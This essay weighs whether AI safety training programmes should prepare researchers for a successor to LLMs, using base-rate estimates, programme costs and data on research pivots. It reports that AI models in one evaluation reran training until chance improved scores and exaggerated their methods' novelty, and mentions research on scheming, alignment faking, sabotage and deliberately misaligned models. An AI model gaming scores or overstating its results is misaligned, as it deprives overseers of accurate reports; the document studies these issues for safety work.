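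Companies that trail the leaders have more reason to gamble on a new kind of AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls LLMs a technological dead end, and *AI Reality Check*, a 2026 podcast, reports that his start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, raised over a billion dollars to build an alternative. LeCun expects the first AGI to use deep learning without being an LLM. Gary Marcus, another prominent critic, expects it to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. The funding makes a new paradigm more likely, but even people who agree that LLMs are a dead end favor different replacements.

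OpenAI defends the current approach by pointing to the history of its own models. Each large improvement in prediction brought abilities that nobody had been sure would appear. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics followed in 2026. OpenAI expects more new abilities as prediction improves, though it can't say which. It has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but LLMs have a long record of improvement, and no rival design has one at a comparable level of ability. For a deadline one or two years away, I would give that record more weight than any argument about what LLMs can never do.

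### A rough base rate

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses Lindy's Law to estimate when the next paradigm will come. This is a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the median wait for an equally big advance is nine more years. Modern deep learning is 16 years old, so the median wait for an advance of that size is 16 years. A simple formula with these medians is

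chance of an advance within t years = t ÷ (T + t),

where T is the number of years since the last advance of that size. The chance reaches 25% after three years for an advance like the transformer and after about five for one like deep learning, and these are the essay's figures too.

| Years until the deadline | Chance of an advance as big as the transformer | Chance of an advance as big as deep learning |
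|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 18% | 11% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% |
| 12 | 57% | 43% |

Two past inventions are not much evidence for a forecast. The essay predicts that the next one will come sooner than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI itself will start to contribute. However, the table gives the chance that someone invents a new design, and a trainee needs to know when that design will become important. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Most of that time went into scaling up, which companies have now done, so the next gap should be shorter. But even a one-year gap would reduce the two-year figure for a transformer-sized advance from 18% to 10%.

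A director who is unsure of the deadline should estimate the chance of an advance before each possible deadline, then average those chances. If the deadline is equally likely to be one year or 12 years away, the chance of an advance as big as the transformer before it is about 34%, the average of 10% for one year and 57% for 12. Using the average deadline of 6.5 years instead would overstate the chance at 42%.

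### How the two dates depend on each other

That average treats the deadline and the new paradigm as unrelated, but they are closely related because some AI system has to bring the deadline about. If the deadline comes very soon, that system is probably one that companies already know how to build.

Suppose, for illustration, that a director gives a 60% chance that LLMs can bring about the deadline and a 40% chance that only a new kind of AI can. Suppose also that LLMs, if they can do it, have a 70% chance of doing it within two years, while a new kind has only a 10% chance of being ready by then. Out of 100 possible futures, the deadline arrives within two years in 46, and LLMs are responsible in 42 of those, or 91%. Two years pass without the deadline in the other 54, and a new kind of AI is necessary in 36 of those, or 67%.

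A new kind of AI is unlikely to matter if the deadline is near, but the chance rises with each year that passes without LLMs bringing about the deadline. In this example, the deadline is more than two years away in 36 of the 40 futures where a new kind of AI is needed. That gives a programme time to train another cohort, so the case for preparing this year's trainees for a new kind of AI is weaker than the 40% figure suggests.

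For the same reason, a director shouldn't combine one forecaster's deadline with another's date for a new kind of AI. Byrnes doesn't expect a new kind of AI before 2030, and the AI Futures Project's November forecast would leave almost no time for it after that. But Byrnes doesn't accept that forecast. He thinks the new kind of AI will itself cause the deadline, so in his view it is almost certain to come first. A director torn between the two views should work out the value of a hedge under each and average the results.

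If Byrnes is right that the new paradigm would go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years, most of the useful preparation has to happen while it still looks irrelevant. Suppose the transition took 18 months and retooling took 12. Researchers who waited for the transition to start would get six months of productive work, while those who had already retooled would get all 18. If the transition took six months, those who waited would get none. The more gradual transition the commenter describes would leave time to retool, so a head start would help less.

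Research by AI could make a new paradigm arrive sooner than past experience suggests. OpenAI gave its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before an improved model suddenly began to produce groundbreaking results. The company thinks something similar could happen in deep learning, where people have often overlooked simple insights for years. It considers it conceivable that many fundamental advances in pre-training will come in quick succession as soon as 2027.

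OpenAI's data do show a sudden change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the logarithm of its models' perplexity. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. But AI was probably not the main cause. OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing power, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the timing fits an ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research and spare computing power all at once. Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve may come from the way OpenAI measured it, but Mowshowitz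 doubts this.

Anthropic may be further along. According to *KI macht sich selber besser*, a German-language news report from stol.it, METR's investigators thought AI might account for 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though they called the figure uncertain. They also found that AI could not yet make major, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) directly tested whether AI can invent a new training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent one as good as a method that people had recently published and that neither model had seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and no internet access, and had to come up with the ideas, run the experiments and analyse the results.

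Neither model came close to matching the human method. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. At equal running times it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups exaggerated how new the methods were. Two newer models still didn't fully match the published method, though they had probably seen it during training.

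This is decent evidence that AI was not about to invent a new paradigm in October 2026, since a new paradigm is a much larger invention than one training method. It is weaker evidence about 2028, because the test covered only one method and OpenAI's experience in mathematics shows how fast such a failure can turn into success.

Even an avalanche of research by AI might not strengthen the case for hedging by training safety researchers for new kinds of AI. Companies will probably ask AI to improve the systems they already sell, and better pre-training would produce better LLMs, not a new kind of AI. If AI did invent a successor on its own, it could probably do most safety research too, and the deadline for most trainees would already have passed. The exception is people who can judge whether AI's safety research would still hold for the successor, which requires understanding which problems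 carry over from one kind of AI to another.

### Preparing for the wrong system

The transformer appeared in 2017, so nobody could have taught a course on LLM safety in 2014. That year, Ord described this difficulty as nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how best to deal with it. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe. It might turn out that AI was not the biggest risk, that this part of the problem was not the critical one, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. They could have achieved more by working later, with better information.

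Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. This was a guess without data, made when surveys put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. When the deadline may be two years away, there is much less time to wait, and most work on current systems doesn't depend on guessing what a future kind of AI will look like, though training specialists as a hedge still does.

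Ord also lists effects that make early work more valuable. One is course setting, because a field heading in the wrong direction gains more by changing direction early. His example is a movement that trains specialists for one risk when it should be building more general skills. A few people studying alternatives to LLMs could show the field that it needs to change direction, even if most of what they learn never becomes useful.

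Education is Ord's main example of self-improvement, which is also more valuable the earlier it happens. But education counts only if the improvement lasts and takes little effort to maintain. General skills meet that condition, but detailed knowledge of a design that nobody builds does not. Growing a field is another reason to start early, since an hour spent bringing people in might produce a hundred hours of work later. A specialist who later teaches others could have this effect if the students have time to become useful.

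The last effect is serial depth. Some work has to be done in stages, as a builder has to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, so adding people can't compress it into the final year. This is the best argument for starting safety research on brain-like AI now, if Byrnes is right that the transition will be short and the research difficult. Ord was least certain of this effect, and noted that examples from business seem to involve a couple of years at most.

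For a hedge, the nearsightedness problem is largely a problem of match. With six equally likely candidates, a course that fits only one of them has a match of 17%. Realistically, some candidates are more likely than others, and a course on one may teach something useful about another. A director can account for both by multiplying the chance of each candidate by the chance that the course would fit it, then adding the results. The table shows this calculation for a course on brain-like AI, using invented figures for a director who expects any new kind of AI to stay fairly close to LLMs.

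| Candidate | Chance that it is the new kind that arrives | Chance that the course fits it | Contribution to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns during use | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Reasons without readable text | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Symbolic hybrid | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Acquires agency before broad knowledge | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Brain-like reinforcement learner | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Designed by other AIs | 10% | 10% | 1% |
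| Something else | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **22%** |

More than half of the match comes from candidates other than brain-like AI, because the designs overlap. The match depends mostly on how much the director trusts Byrnes. If the chance of brain-like AI were 80% and the other candidates' chances shrank in proportion, the match would be about 75%. At 40%, which is consistent with the commenter's "less than half", it would be about 45%.

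Few specific designs deserve that much confidence. A reader of *I am worried about near term non LLM AI developments* set up a prediction market on whether a model using HRM, a compact alternative to LLMs, would efficiently reach the level of GPT-4. The market's estimate was 12%, and later 9%. Another reader pointed out that prices this low are imprecise, because betting against the event ties up a lot of money for a small gain. Reaching GPT-4's level is also easier than replacing LLMs.

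The chance that the course will be useful is the match multiplied by the chance that a new kind of AI arrives before the deadline. If the deadline is two years away and a transformer-sized advance has an 18% chance of arriving by then, a match of 22% gives the course a 4% chance of being useful. Even a match of 50% gives only 9%, close to Ord's guess of less than a tenth. A director who also applied Ord's discount would be double-counting, because much of it reflects the same risk of preparing for the wrong thing.

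With a general hedge, the director doesn't have to pick a candidate. If the material had a 50% chance of fitting whichever kind of AI arrived, its match would be 50% however the director divided the probability among the candidates. But broad principles may fit poorly. If the material were so abstract that it had only a 15% chance of helping with any real system, even the course on brain-like AI would be the better choice.

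## What training costs in time and in work on today's systems

Training that probably won't fit the next kind of AI can still be a worthwhile hedge if it uses few enough resources, mainly time. Anyone can look up how long a course lasts, but the amount of safety research lost also depends on how good the trainees are, what they would have worked on, and whether they go back to that work afterwards.

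### What MATS offers and costs

MATS, the largest AI safety research fellowship, is the obvious benchmark for training on current systems. It received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short and scored the rest, then mentors ranked the finalists. In the empirical track, research skills made up half of the score, and applicants whose experience was far from their chosen projects lost up to 40% of that half. Many fellows therefore arrive with some of the skills they need.

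Each MATS summer fellow received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, plus housing, meals, travel and a research manager. The programme lasts 12 weeks, but MATS expects about 75% of fellows to continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which would bring their total time to between 9 and 15 months.

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 when raising money for the 2026 programmes. The cost is rising. According to MATS, the stipend was $5,000 a month for the 10-week autumn cohort, which finished on 4 December, and will be $6,400 a month for the winter cohort. For summer 2027, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing. The total of $43,200 is more than Kidd's figure for the whole cost of an additional fellow.

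Fellows work 40 hours a week, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, so 12 weeks is 12/52 of a working year. A fellow therefore supplies at most 0.23 researcher-years during the programme, because a researcher-year assumes someone who is already competent.

### What alumni do afterwards

About 75% of the people who finished MATS before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Kidd's earlier figure for people who finished before 2025 was 80%, and 10% had founded a safety organisation or team. The drop could mean that jobs have become harder to find, or only that recent alumni have had less time to look.

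Neither figure measures how much difference MATS made, because someone chosen from 18 applicants had good prospects anyway. A better test would compare the lowest-ranked applicants each mentor accepted with the highest-ranked ones the mentor turned down, since the two groups should be nearly equally able. MATS has the ranked lists to do this.

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 chose to respond. It warns that the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 respondents named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. If much of the benefit comes from the programme's name, the contacts and the reference, a trainee who spent two of the twelve weeks on something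 else would lose less than a sixth of that benefit. But a mentor who had seen only four weeks of research would have little to write about in a reference.

In 2024, a first public result typically took about six months, judging by the winter 2023–24 MATS programme. It had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, and its main part lasted ten weeks. The 36 scholars who went on to a four-month extension told MATS that after ten weeks they had built up momentum but were far from publishable results. By the end of the extension, about 75% had published something, if only a blog post or some code.

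Five months after the extension, 11 of the 18 people who replied (61%) were working full time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work and three (17%) had no job. Many had hoped to join a leading AI company's safety team, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. These results come from a time when the field was smaller and had fewer jobs, but they suggest that some of the work a hedge appears to displace would never have happened.

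### How soon newcomers become useful

Asya Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, on the team that pays for much of the field's training and gave away over $150 million in 2025. In the comments on Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a reader asked whether short timelines should push people out of training others and into direct work. Bergal replied that short timelines count somewhat against programmes for high-school students, but that in many other cases, including some university students, people had started doing useful work less than a year after first getting involved. Bergal therefore thought most training would still look very good even if timelines were very short.

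The careers in Bergal's essay vary more than this suggests. Max Nadeau had three weeks to learn the material for a machine-learning bootcamp before helping to teach it, which led to a research internship. Marius Hobbhahn was given a book about superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015, began doing safety research in 2022, and founded the research organisation Apollo after MATS in 2023. He spent much of that time on degrees, so his path took one year if counted from 2022 and eight if counted from 2015.

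A funder also mostly meets the people for whom training worked. In 2023, Bergal's team surveyed 329 people about what had influenced their careers, and 60% put a programme the team funded among their top four influences. But the team surveyed only people who already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so it missed anyone who had taken the same courses and given up.

Bergal's estimate is believable for strong newcomers, and it suggests that a long hedge would substantially delay their useful work. If someone can become useful within a year, six more months of preparation lengthens the wait by at least half, while one more month lengthens it by about a tenth if they need nearly the full year.

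### Training that does not depend on today's models

AFFINE's seminar is the clearest recent example of a general hedge. It ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026, and attendance, room and board were free, according to AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) gives a planned budget of $179,520, which a private funder covered. With 30 participants, that is about $6,000 per participant, or $1,400 per participant per week.

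MATS costs about $3,400 a week by Kidd's figure. The summer stipend and computing budget make up $2,250 of that, and without them MATS would be slightly cheaper than AFFINE. A hedge program that paid its participants properly would cost more than AFFINE did, but it would still spend less on computing than MATS.

Participants found it hard to believe that the organisers did not want research from them. They kept looking for a hidden goal until the organisers told them directly that the point was not anything they could make real progress on in a month.

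There is no output to judge, so the only results are participants' own ratings. On average, they gave 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend the seminar, 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem, and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. But they gave the productivity rating only about a month after leaving. A director also can't use these ratings to choose between the two kinds of training, because MATS fellows rated their own programme highly too, at 9.4.

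Before the AFFINE seminar, Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research, commented that he thought the proposal had no model of how people become good at it. In Mayer's experience, students escape into learning linear algebra because the next step is more obvious in a textbook than in the alignment problem. Mateusz Bagiński, the lead organiser, replied that the month was for understanding the problem and that research skills would come in an 11-month follow-up fellowship, though most people would probably not acquire them even then.

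Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had spent about seven years on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supported the project but thought that learning to approach the problem probably takes multiple years. Without further support, some of what people learn in a month might go to waste. If that is right, one month understates the time this type of training takes. Thirty people for a month is 2.5 years of full-time work. Keeping ten of them for another 11 months, as AFFINE's full plan proposed, would add 9.2 years.

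The cost would grow even faster. The full plan had a budget of $1,616,120, or up to $144,000 for each of the ten fellows on top of the seminar. A frugal version would have added about $60,000 to support perhaps three to seven people on minimal stipends at a residence in Blackpool. After the seminar, AFFINE still hoped to start a longer fellowship. It had scheduled a second seminar for January, and the organisers were asking for two months' minimum-wage pay.

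In the comments, Lucius Bushnaq made the best argument for a hedge that takes little time. Bushnaq wrote that MATS graduates often seem not to have heard even the basic case for why alignment might be hard. This is an impression from conversations, but a director could easily check it. If it is true of a cohort, a few days of teaching could fill the gap without anyone giving up a month.

Other programmes offer longer or more structured theory training. Iliad's *Announcing* describes a one-month taught course in London on subjects such as learning theory and agent foundations (the mathematics of goal-directed systems). A three-month mentored fellowship follows, for people who can do original research. The course also covers interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so it is only partly a hedge against new kinds of AI.

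The PIBBSS Fellowship, run by PrincInt, pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience and economics with AI safety mentors for three months. PrincInt offers two-year postdocs in Toronto on mathematical foundations. MATS has also started a longer program, a Residency of 6 to 24 months, explaining that foundational problems often require years of concentrated effort.

A doctorate takes the longest. People who received US PhDs in computer and information science in 2024 had taken a median of 5.6 years from the start of the doctoral programme, according to NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. Someone who started in autumn 2027 and took that long would finish in 2033. But doctoral students do research as they train, so much of that time can produce useful work.

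| Programme | Length | Years of full-time work | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFFINE seminar | 1 month | 0.08 | About $6,000 per person in the planned budget |
| Iliad Intensive | 1 month | 0.08 | Travel, housing and communal meals provided |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | 0.19 | $5,000 stipend and $8,000 of computing a month |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | 0.23 | About $40,800 per additional fellow |
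| PIBBSS Fellowship | 3 months | 0.25 | $4,000 stipend a month and housing support |
| AFFINE seminar and full fellowship | 12 months | 1.0 | About $150,000 per fellow in the planned budget |
| US computer science PhD | 5.6 years (median) | 5.6 | Varies by university |

### The costs of adding a hedge

If a programme adds eight weeks or six months of hedged training before its usual course, that takes 0.15 or 0.5 years of the trainee's own time.

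A trainee who spends eight weeks on the hedge still has to spend eight weeks as a beginner afterwards. If the deadline is fixed, they therefore lose eight weeks from the end of their working time, when they are most experienced. For a trainee who would work at 30% of a competent researcher's rate at first and 80% by the deadline, that is a loss of 0.12 researcher-years, compared with 0.05 if the eight weeks came from the start. The real figure could be higher if AI tools make people much more productive by then, or close to zero if AI has overtaken the trainee.

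Mentors' time is scarcer than trainees'. A typical MATS cohort has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, compared with 20 mentors for 63 scholars three years ago. If a mentor spends two hours a week on a trainee, an eight-week course takes 16 hours of the mentor's time. If the mentor is also five times as productive as the trainee, those hours are worth two weeks of the trainee's work, which adds a quarter to the eight weeks the trainee gives up. But a theory course may draw its mentors from people who don't work on current systems, in which case their mentoring doesn't reduce near-term output. AFFINE also saved mentors' time by having participants teach one another.

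A hedge adds to the cost of stipends and housing if it makes a course longer, but not if it replaces part of the course. At AFFINE's rate, eight more weeks cost about $11,000 a person and six more months about $36,000. At MATS's rate, they cost about $27,000 and $88,000. The same money would support another fellow for the same length of time. If money limits a programme, extending one person's course could therefore mean losing both that person's work and the work of the fellow it could have supported. Money may not be the limit for long, since Kairos and Constellation report in their post on the field's shortage of generalists that many people expect funding to expand significantly over the next two to three years, and they see people as the bottleneck.

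A short course can also delay a trainee by more than its own length. According to MATS, its autumn cohort finished on 4 December and its next cohort starts on 19 January. A month-long seminar would fit between the two, but an eight-week one would end ten days too late. A trainee who missed the January start would have to wait 19 weeks for the next cohort, which starts on 1 June. That is 0.36 years, more than twice the length of the hedge. AFFINE's second seminar is in January, so anyone who wants to do both programmes probably faces this clash. Trainees could do other useful work while they waited, so 0.36 years is an upper limit on the time lost.

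A director could fit the hedge into the existing course instead of lengthening it, but that would take time from research, and MATS scholars already found ten weeks too short to finish a piece of research. If the hedge took eight of the twelve weeks, many projects would barely get going in the remaining month, so the course would probably lose more than two-thirds of its research output. A one-week hedge would do much less harm, and fellows who continue into the extension could make up the week then.

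### Delays and lasting changes of field

The largest loss of work on today's systems may come after the course ends, because some trainees will like the new subject so much that they never return. Someone who believes in the hedge would count that as a success, and AFFINE hoped to keep about a third of its participants on the problem for another year. But a permanent move reduces near-term output every year until the deadline, whereas a delay reduces it only once.

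If a hedge lasts d years, the deadline is T years away, and a share s of the trainees never go back to current systems, the loss per trainee is

near-term output lost = q × [d + s × (T − d)],

where q is how productive the trainee would have been, compared with a competent safety researcher. The first term in the brackets is the delay, which affects everyone. The second is the remaining working time of those who leave.

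The table applies this to the hundred-place programme, assuming that ten people leave for good and that everyone would have been fully competent (q = 1). If the trainees would have been half as productive, the figures halve.

| Added training | Deadline | Researcher-years lost to the delay | Researcher-years lost because ten people leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks | 2 years | 15 | 18 |
| Eight weeks | 12 years | 15 | 118 |
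| Six months | 2 years | 50 | 15 |
| Six months | 12 years | 50 | 115 |

If the deadline is two years away, the eight-week course loses more work on today's systems through departures than through delay once more than one trainee in 12 leaves that work for good. If the deadline is 12 years away, the threshold is one in 77. A director with long timelines should therefore worry less about the length of the course and more about where its graduates end up. The six-month course might also change more people's minds, which the table doesn't take into account.

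Nobody has measured how many people a hedge diverts from work on today's systems. Some people who attend a theory seminar had already decided to do theory, so they shouldn't be counted as diverted. Several of AFFINE's participants wanted careers in governance or public communication, so they would not have produced technical research either. A programme could estimate how many people it diverts by asking applicants about their plans before the course and checking again a year later.

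### What the lost research is worth

Some lost researcher-years matter more than others. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, commissioned models to compare training programmes in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). This unit weights a researcher's time by ability, by type of researcher (a PhD student relative to a research scientist, for example), and by the topic's relevance relative to adversarial robustness, which means making AI reliable against deliberate attempts to fool it. The benefit of a programme is the number of QARYs expected with it minus the number expected without it.

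Suppose an hour of a trainee's time is worth half an hour of a scientist's, the trainee is of standard ability, and the topic is as relevant as adversarial robustness. Eight weeks of work is then worth 0.08 QARYs, or 0.23 if the topic is three times as relevant. The amount of research a hedge gives up can therefore depend more on the choice of project than on the hedge's length.

The models' estimates for whole programmes varied enormously. A student group that cost $350,000 produced an estimated 50 QARYs, or about 140 per million dollars. The Atlas Fellowship, a rationality programme with some AI safety content, produced 4.7 per million. A $5,200 social event at a machine-learning conference supposedly produced 150 QARYs, or 29,000 per million. That is three times the student group's total, and it must depend mostly on guesses about how many researchers the event influenced. The Center calls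 the models a starting point for discussion, and the QARY as a unit is more useful than the results.

The models also discounted research by 20% for each year it came later, on the grounds that early researchers have more influence over a small, fast-growing field. At that rate, a year of research now is worth six years of research eight years from now. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, perhaps because it requires more advanced AI models, a year now would be worth only 0.23 years of research eight years from now. A six-month delay would reduce the value of work that still gets done by 11% under the first assumption and increase it by about 10% under the second.

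Career lengths have also changed since 2023. With the 20% discount, one person's eight years of work are worth 4.2 years of work today, but two years are worth only 1.8. A director who expects the deadline in two years should therefore cut any estimate based on an eight-year career by more than half, for both current-systems training and hedged training.

Counting research papers gives a more concrete estimate of the work lost to training. By early 2026, MATS's 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers, or about one for every three fellows. If fellows spent an average of six months in the programme, each paper took about 1.5 years of fellows' time, and eight weeks of one fellow's time produced about a tenth of a paper. Thirty trainees on an eight-week hedge would then write about three fewer papers in total. This is a crude measure, since papers vary greatly in quality and much useful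 safety work never becomes a paper.

The average also overstates what the field loses when one more person doesn't do research. Kairos and Constellation count more than 20 research fellowships and think that additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially outside the top 10% of talent. Organisations told them that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. If a trainee doesn't apply for such a job, the employer loses only the difference between its first and second choices.

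Kairos and Constellation made this argument while announcing a programme for generalists, so they had a reason to play down the need for researchers. The argument also applies less to the strongest trainees. In Kyvik's 1989 study of Norwegian universities, the more productive half of the staff produced almost 85% of the output. If output in safety research is similarly uneven, a hedge that attracts the best people in a cohort could take several times as much work away from today's systems as one that attracts average people, even if both take the same number of weeks.

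A more radical view comes from a reader who disagreed with the guess that half of newcomers will always lag behind AI. This reader argued that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research. The reader thinks most of it comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI and what is at stake, and from building tools that could help companies or countries coordinate. The reader also thinks most current alignment work is useless, but adds that most work in any field is. If this is right, losing eight weeks of research would matter very little, whoever would have done it.

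The person who made the guess replied that research ability still matters indirectly. People who can't contribute get fewer chances to learn and advance, because mentors and collaborators gain little from working with them. The first reader was not persuaded, since writers and people who advise policymakers may not need those chances, and saw fewer new employees at AI companies as an advantage. The two agreed more about policy and communications, where the person who made the guess accepted that AI's lead in research matters much less.

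Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood, values the research more highly. He told Bergal that MATS had helped produce a huge amount of AI safety research that he was happy to see exist. Neither side offers a measurement. They disagree partly about whether to judge research by its typical result or its best one, since a field can depend on a few useful papers even if most are useless.

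If the sceptic is right that research on today's systems rarely matters, a director who hedges gives up little of value by doing less of it. But research on a new kind of AI may rarely matter either, so the hedge may also bring less benefit. The sceptic's view therefore favours a hedge only if it does something besides prepare researchers. AFFINE, a theory seminar, may have done so by accident. Its organisers at first thought it a flaw that some participants wanted to work in governance, but those participants later said the seminar had been much more useful to them than events about governance.

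## How fast researchers trained on today's systems can retool

A hedge can save only the work that researchers would otherwise lose while they retool. Suppose a researcher's usefulness falls by half when a new kind of AI arrives, then recovers steadily. If the recovery takes eight weeks, the researcher loses the equivalent of two weeks' work. Eight weeks of advance training would then not be worthwhile, even if the director knew exactly what was coming, unless a week's work became at least four times as valuable after the change. If the recovery takes 18 months, the loss is almost 20 weeks, and the same training could easily be worthwhile.

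### What carries over to a new kind of AI

The 2026 Alignment Forum essay that ranks possible successors to LLMs by similarity makes the fullest case that researchers' skills would largely transfer. It assumes the new systems are at least as capable as today's LLMs but not wildly superhuman, and that people can train them to do specific things.

Behavioural tests should carry over best. A tester records what a system does in a given situation without looking inside it, so its design hardly matters. The essay predicts that tests for dangerous abilities, scheming against developers, and pretending to accept training will work on other kinds of AI without modification. The software for running the tests should carry over too, including automated auditors that question a model at length. This seems right for any system that can take instructions and answer in words. For one that can't, a tester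 would first have to build new situations.

Interpretability depends more on an AI's design, but the essay argues that a decent amount of it would still apply to a different kind of AI. A common method breaks a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once, then works out what each represents from the inputs that activate it. A different kind of AI should also need only a small part of its knowledge for any one task, and in any system a handful of active components is easier to follow than thousands.

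The essay also suggests, more ambitiously, that AIs trained on the same world may represent it in similar ways. Researchers could then translate the activity inside an unfamiliar system into terms that an LLM can put into English. People have already translated between different models' numerical representations of text without training on matched examples. But those models had all learned from text, and a brain-like system might be much harder to translate. The essay gives no principled reason to expect methods for steering a model by adjusting its internal activity to carry over.

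Many safety experiments use models that researchers have made misaligned on purpose. In one, researchers trained a model to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and other researchers tried to uncover this hidden aim. In another, researchers trained a model on tasks with flaws it could exploit for a higher score, to see how the rest of its behaviour changed. Both experiments need only a trainable system, and the second could perhaps reuse the same tasks. Honesty training, such as teaching a model to confess at the end of a conversation to anything it did wrong, might carry over too. The essay calls this plausible but offers no evidence.

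Work on readable reasoning is the clearest exception. Someone who has spent two years learning to monitor a system's reasoning steps needs another specialism if future systems don't write them out.

A less obvious problem is generalisation, meaning how a system behaves in situations unlike its training. A questionnaire that reliably picks out flattering LLMs might predict nothing about another kind of AI. Flaws that researchers train into a new system might resemble naturally arising flaws less than they do in LLMs. The new systems may also be better at recognising a test and behaving well during it. In each case, a researcher could run the old experiment on the first day but misread the result, and so overestimate how well their skills transfer.

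The essay is mainly about whether research findings carry over to new kinds of AI, but a director needs to know how well researchers can retool. The essay predicts that LLM coding assistants will rerun many of the old experiments on the new system. The findings would then carry over, but a researcher whose main skill was running such experiments would have little to add. Knowing which experiments are worth running would still matter, and the essay argues that people also learn this by working on LLMs.

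Some researchers might not have to retool. If developers used LLMs to help build, train or monitor a new kind of AI, somebody would have to make sure those LLMs weren't sabotaging the work or exaggerating its success. A researcher who knew how to do that could continue in much the same job after the new AI arrived. The drawback is that more trustworthy LLMs would also help companies build the new AI faster.

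The essay concludes that researchers could replicate most recent alignment work on other kinds of AI, except for work on written reasoning. The writer reached this conclusion by looking through papers, without trying the experiments on a non-LLM system, and wanted to check that a planned career in LLM alignment made sense. The essay leaves opportunity cost aside, but if it is right about transfer, training for other kinds of AI is less useful as a hedge, because researchers who skip it lose less when AI changes.

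### The pivot penalty

Data from other sciences are less encouraging about how well researchers do on unfamiliar ground. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, analysed 25.8 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2015. They measured how far each paper departed from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those the author had cited over the previous three years:

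pivot size = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a is a list of how often the new paper cites each journal and b is the same list for the earlier work. The result is 0 if the mix of journals is identical and 1 if the new paper cites none of the old ones. An author who used to cite journals A and B equally, and now cites B and C equally, has a pivot size of 0.5. For a paper with several authors, the study takes the average.

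Papers with the smallest pivots ranked among the 5% most cited in their field and year 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% for papers with the largest pivots. Average citations ranged from roughly 30% above the norm for the smallest pivots to 55% below it for the largest.

Large pivots are also harder to publish. Hill and colleagues tracked 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018 (papers posted online before a journal accepts them). Within five years, journals or similar venues had published nearly all of the preprints with the smallest pivots, but only two-thirds of those with the largest. Counting the unpublished third as misses would lower the hit rate for the largest pivots from 2.2% to about 1.5%.

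Few safety researchers would move as far as the most extreme pivots in these data, so a better comparison may be a scientist publishing for the first time in another of the study's 22 broad fields. When scientists make this move, the average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to 0.7, and the chance of a hit falls by about 40%.

Part of the gap arises because people who pivot differ from those who don't. When the study compares each researcher's papers only with that person's other papers, the gap shrinks but doesn't disappear.

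Retractions provide a stronger test because they push researchers to move who might otherwise have stayed. The study looked at researchers who had cited, but not written, any of 13,455 retracted papers. After a retraction, these researchers moved further from their earlier work than similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year, and their share of hits fell. The retraction may also have hurt them in other ways, since some of their own results now rested on a discredited paper. Even so, the finding makes it harder to attribute the whole penalty to weaker researchers being more likely to move.

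The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest parallel to the arrival of a new kind of AI, because an important subject appeared suddenly and researchers from many fields moved to it at once. The study found about 95,500 papers on COVID-19 from 2020. These were too recent to have many citations, so the study rated each one by how often its journal had published hits in the past. Authors whose COVID-19 work was further from their previous research tended to publish it in journals where hits had been rarer.

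However, larger pivots were associated with weaker journals in only 60% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with 90% for other papers from the same year. This may be because nobody was an expert on the new virus in January 2020, so newcomers in some fields had less to catch up on.

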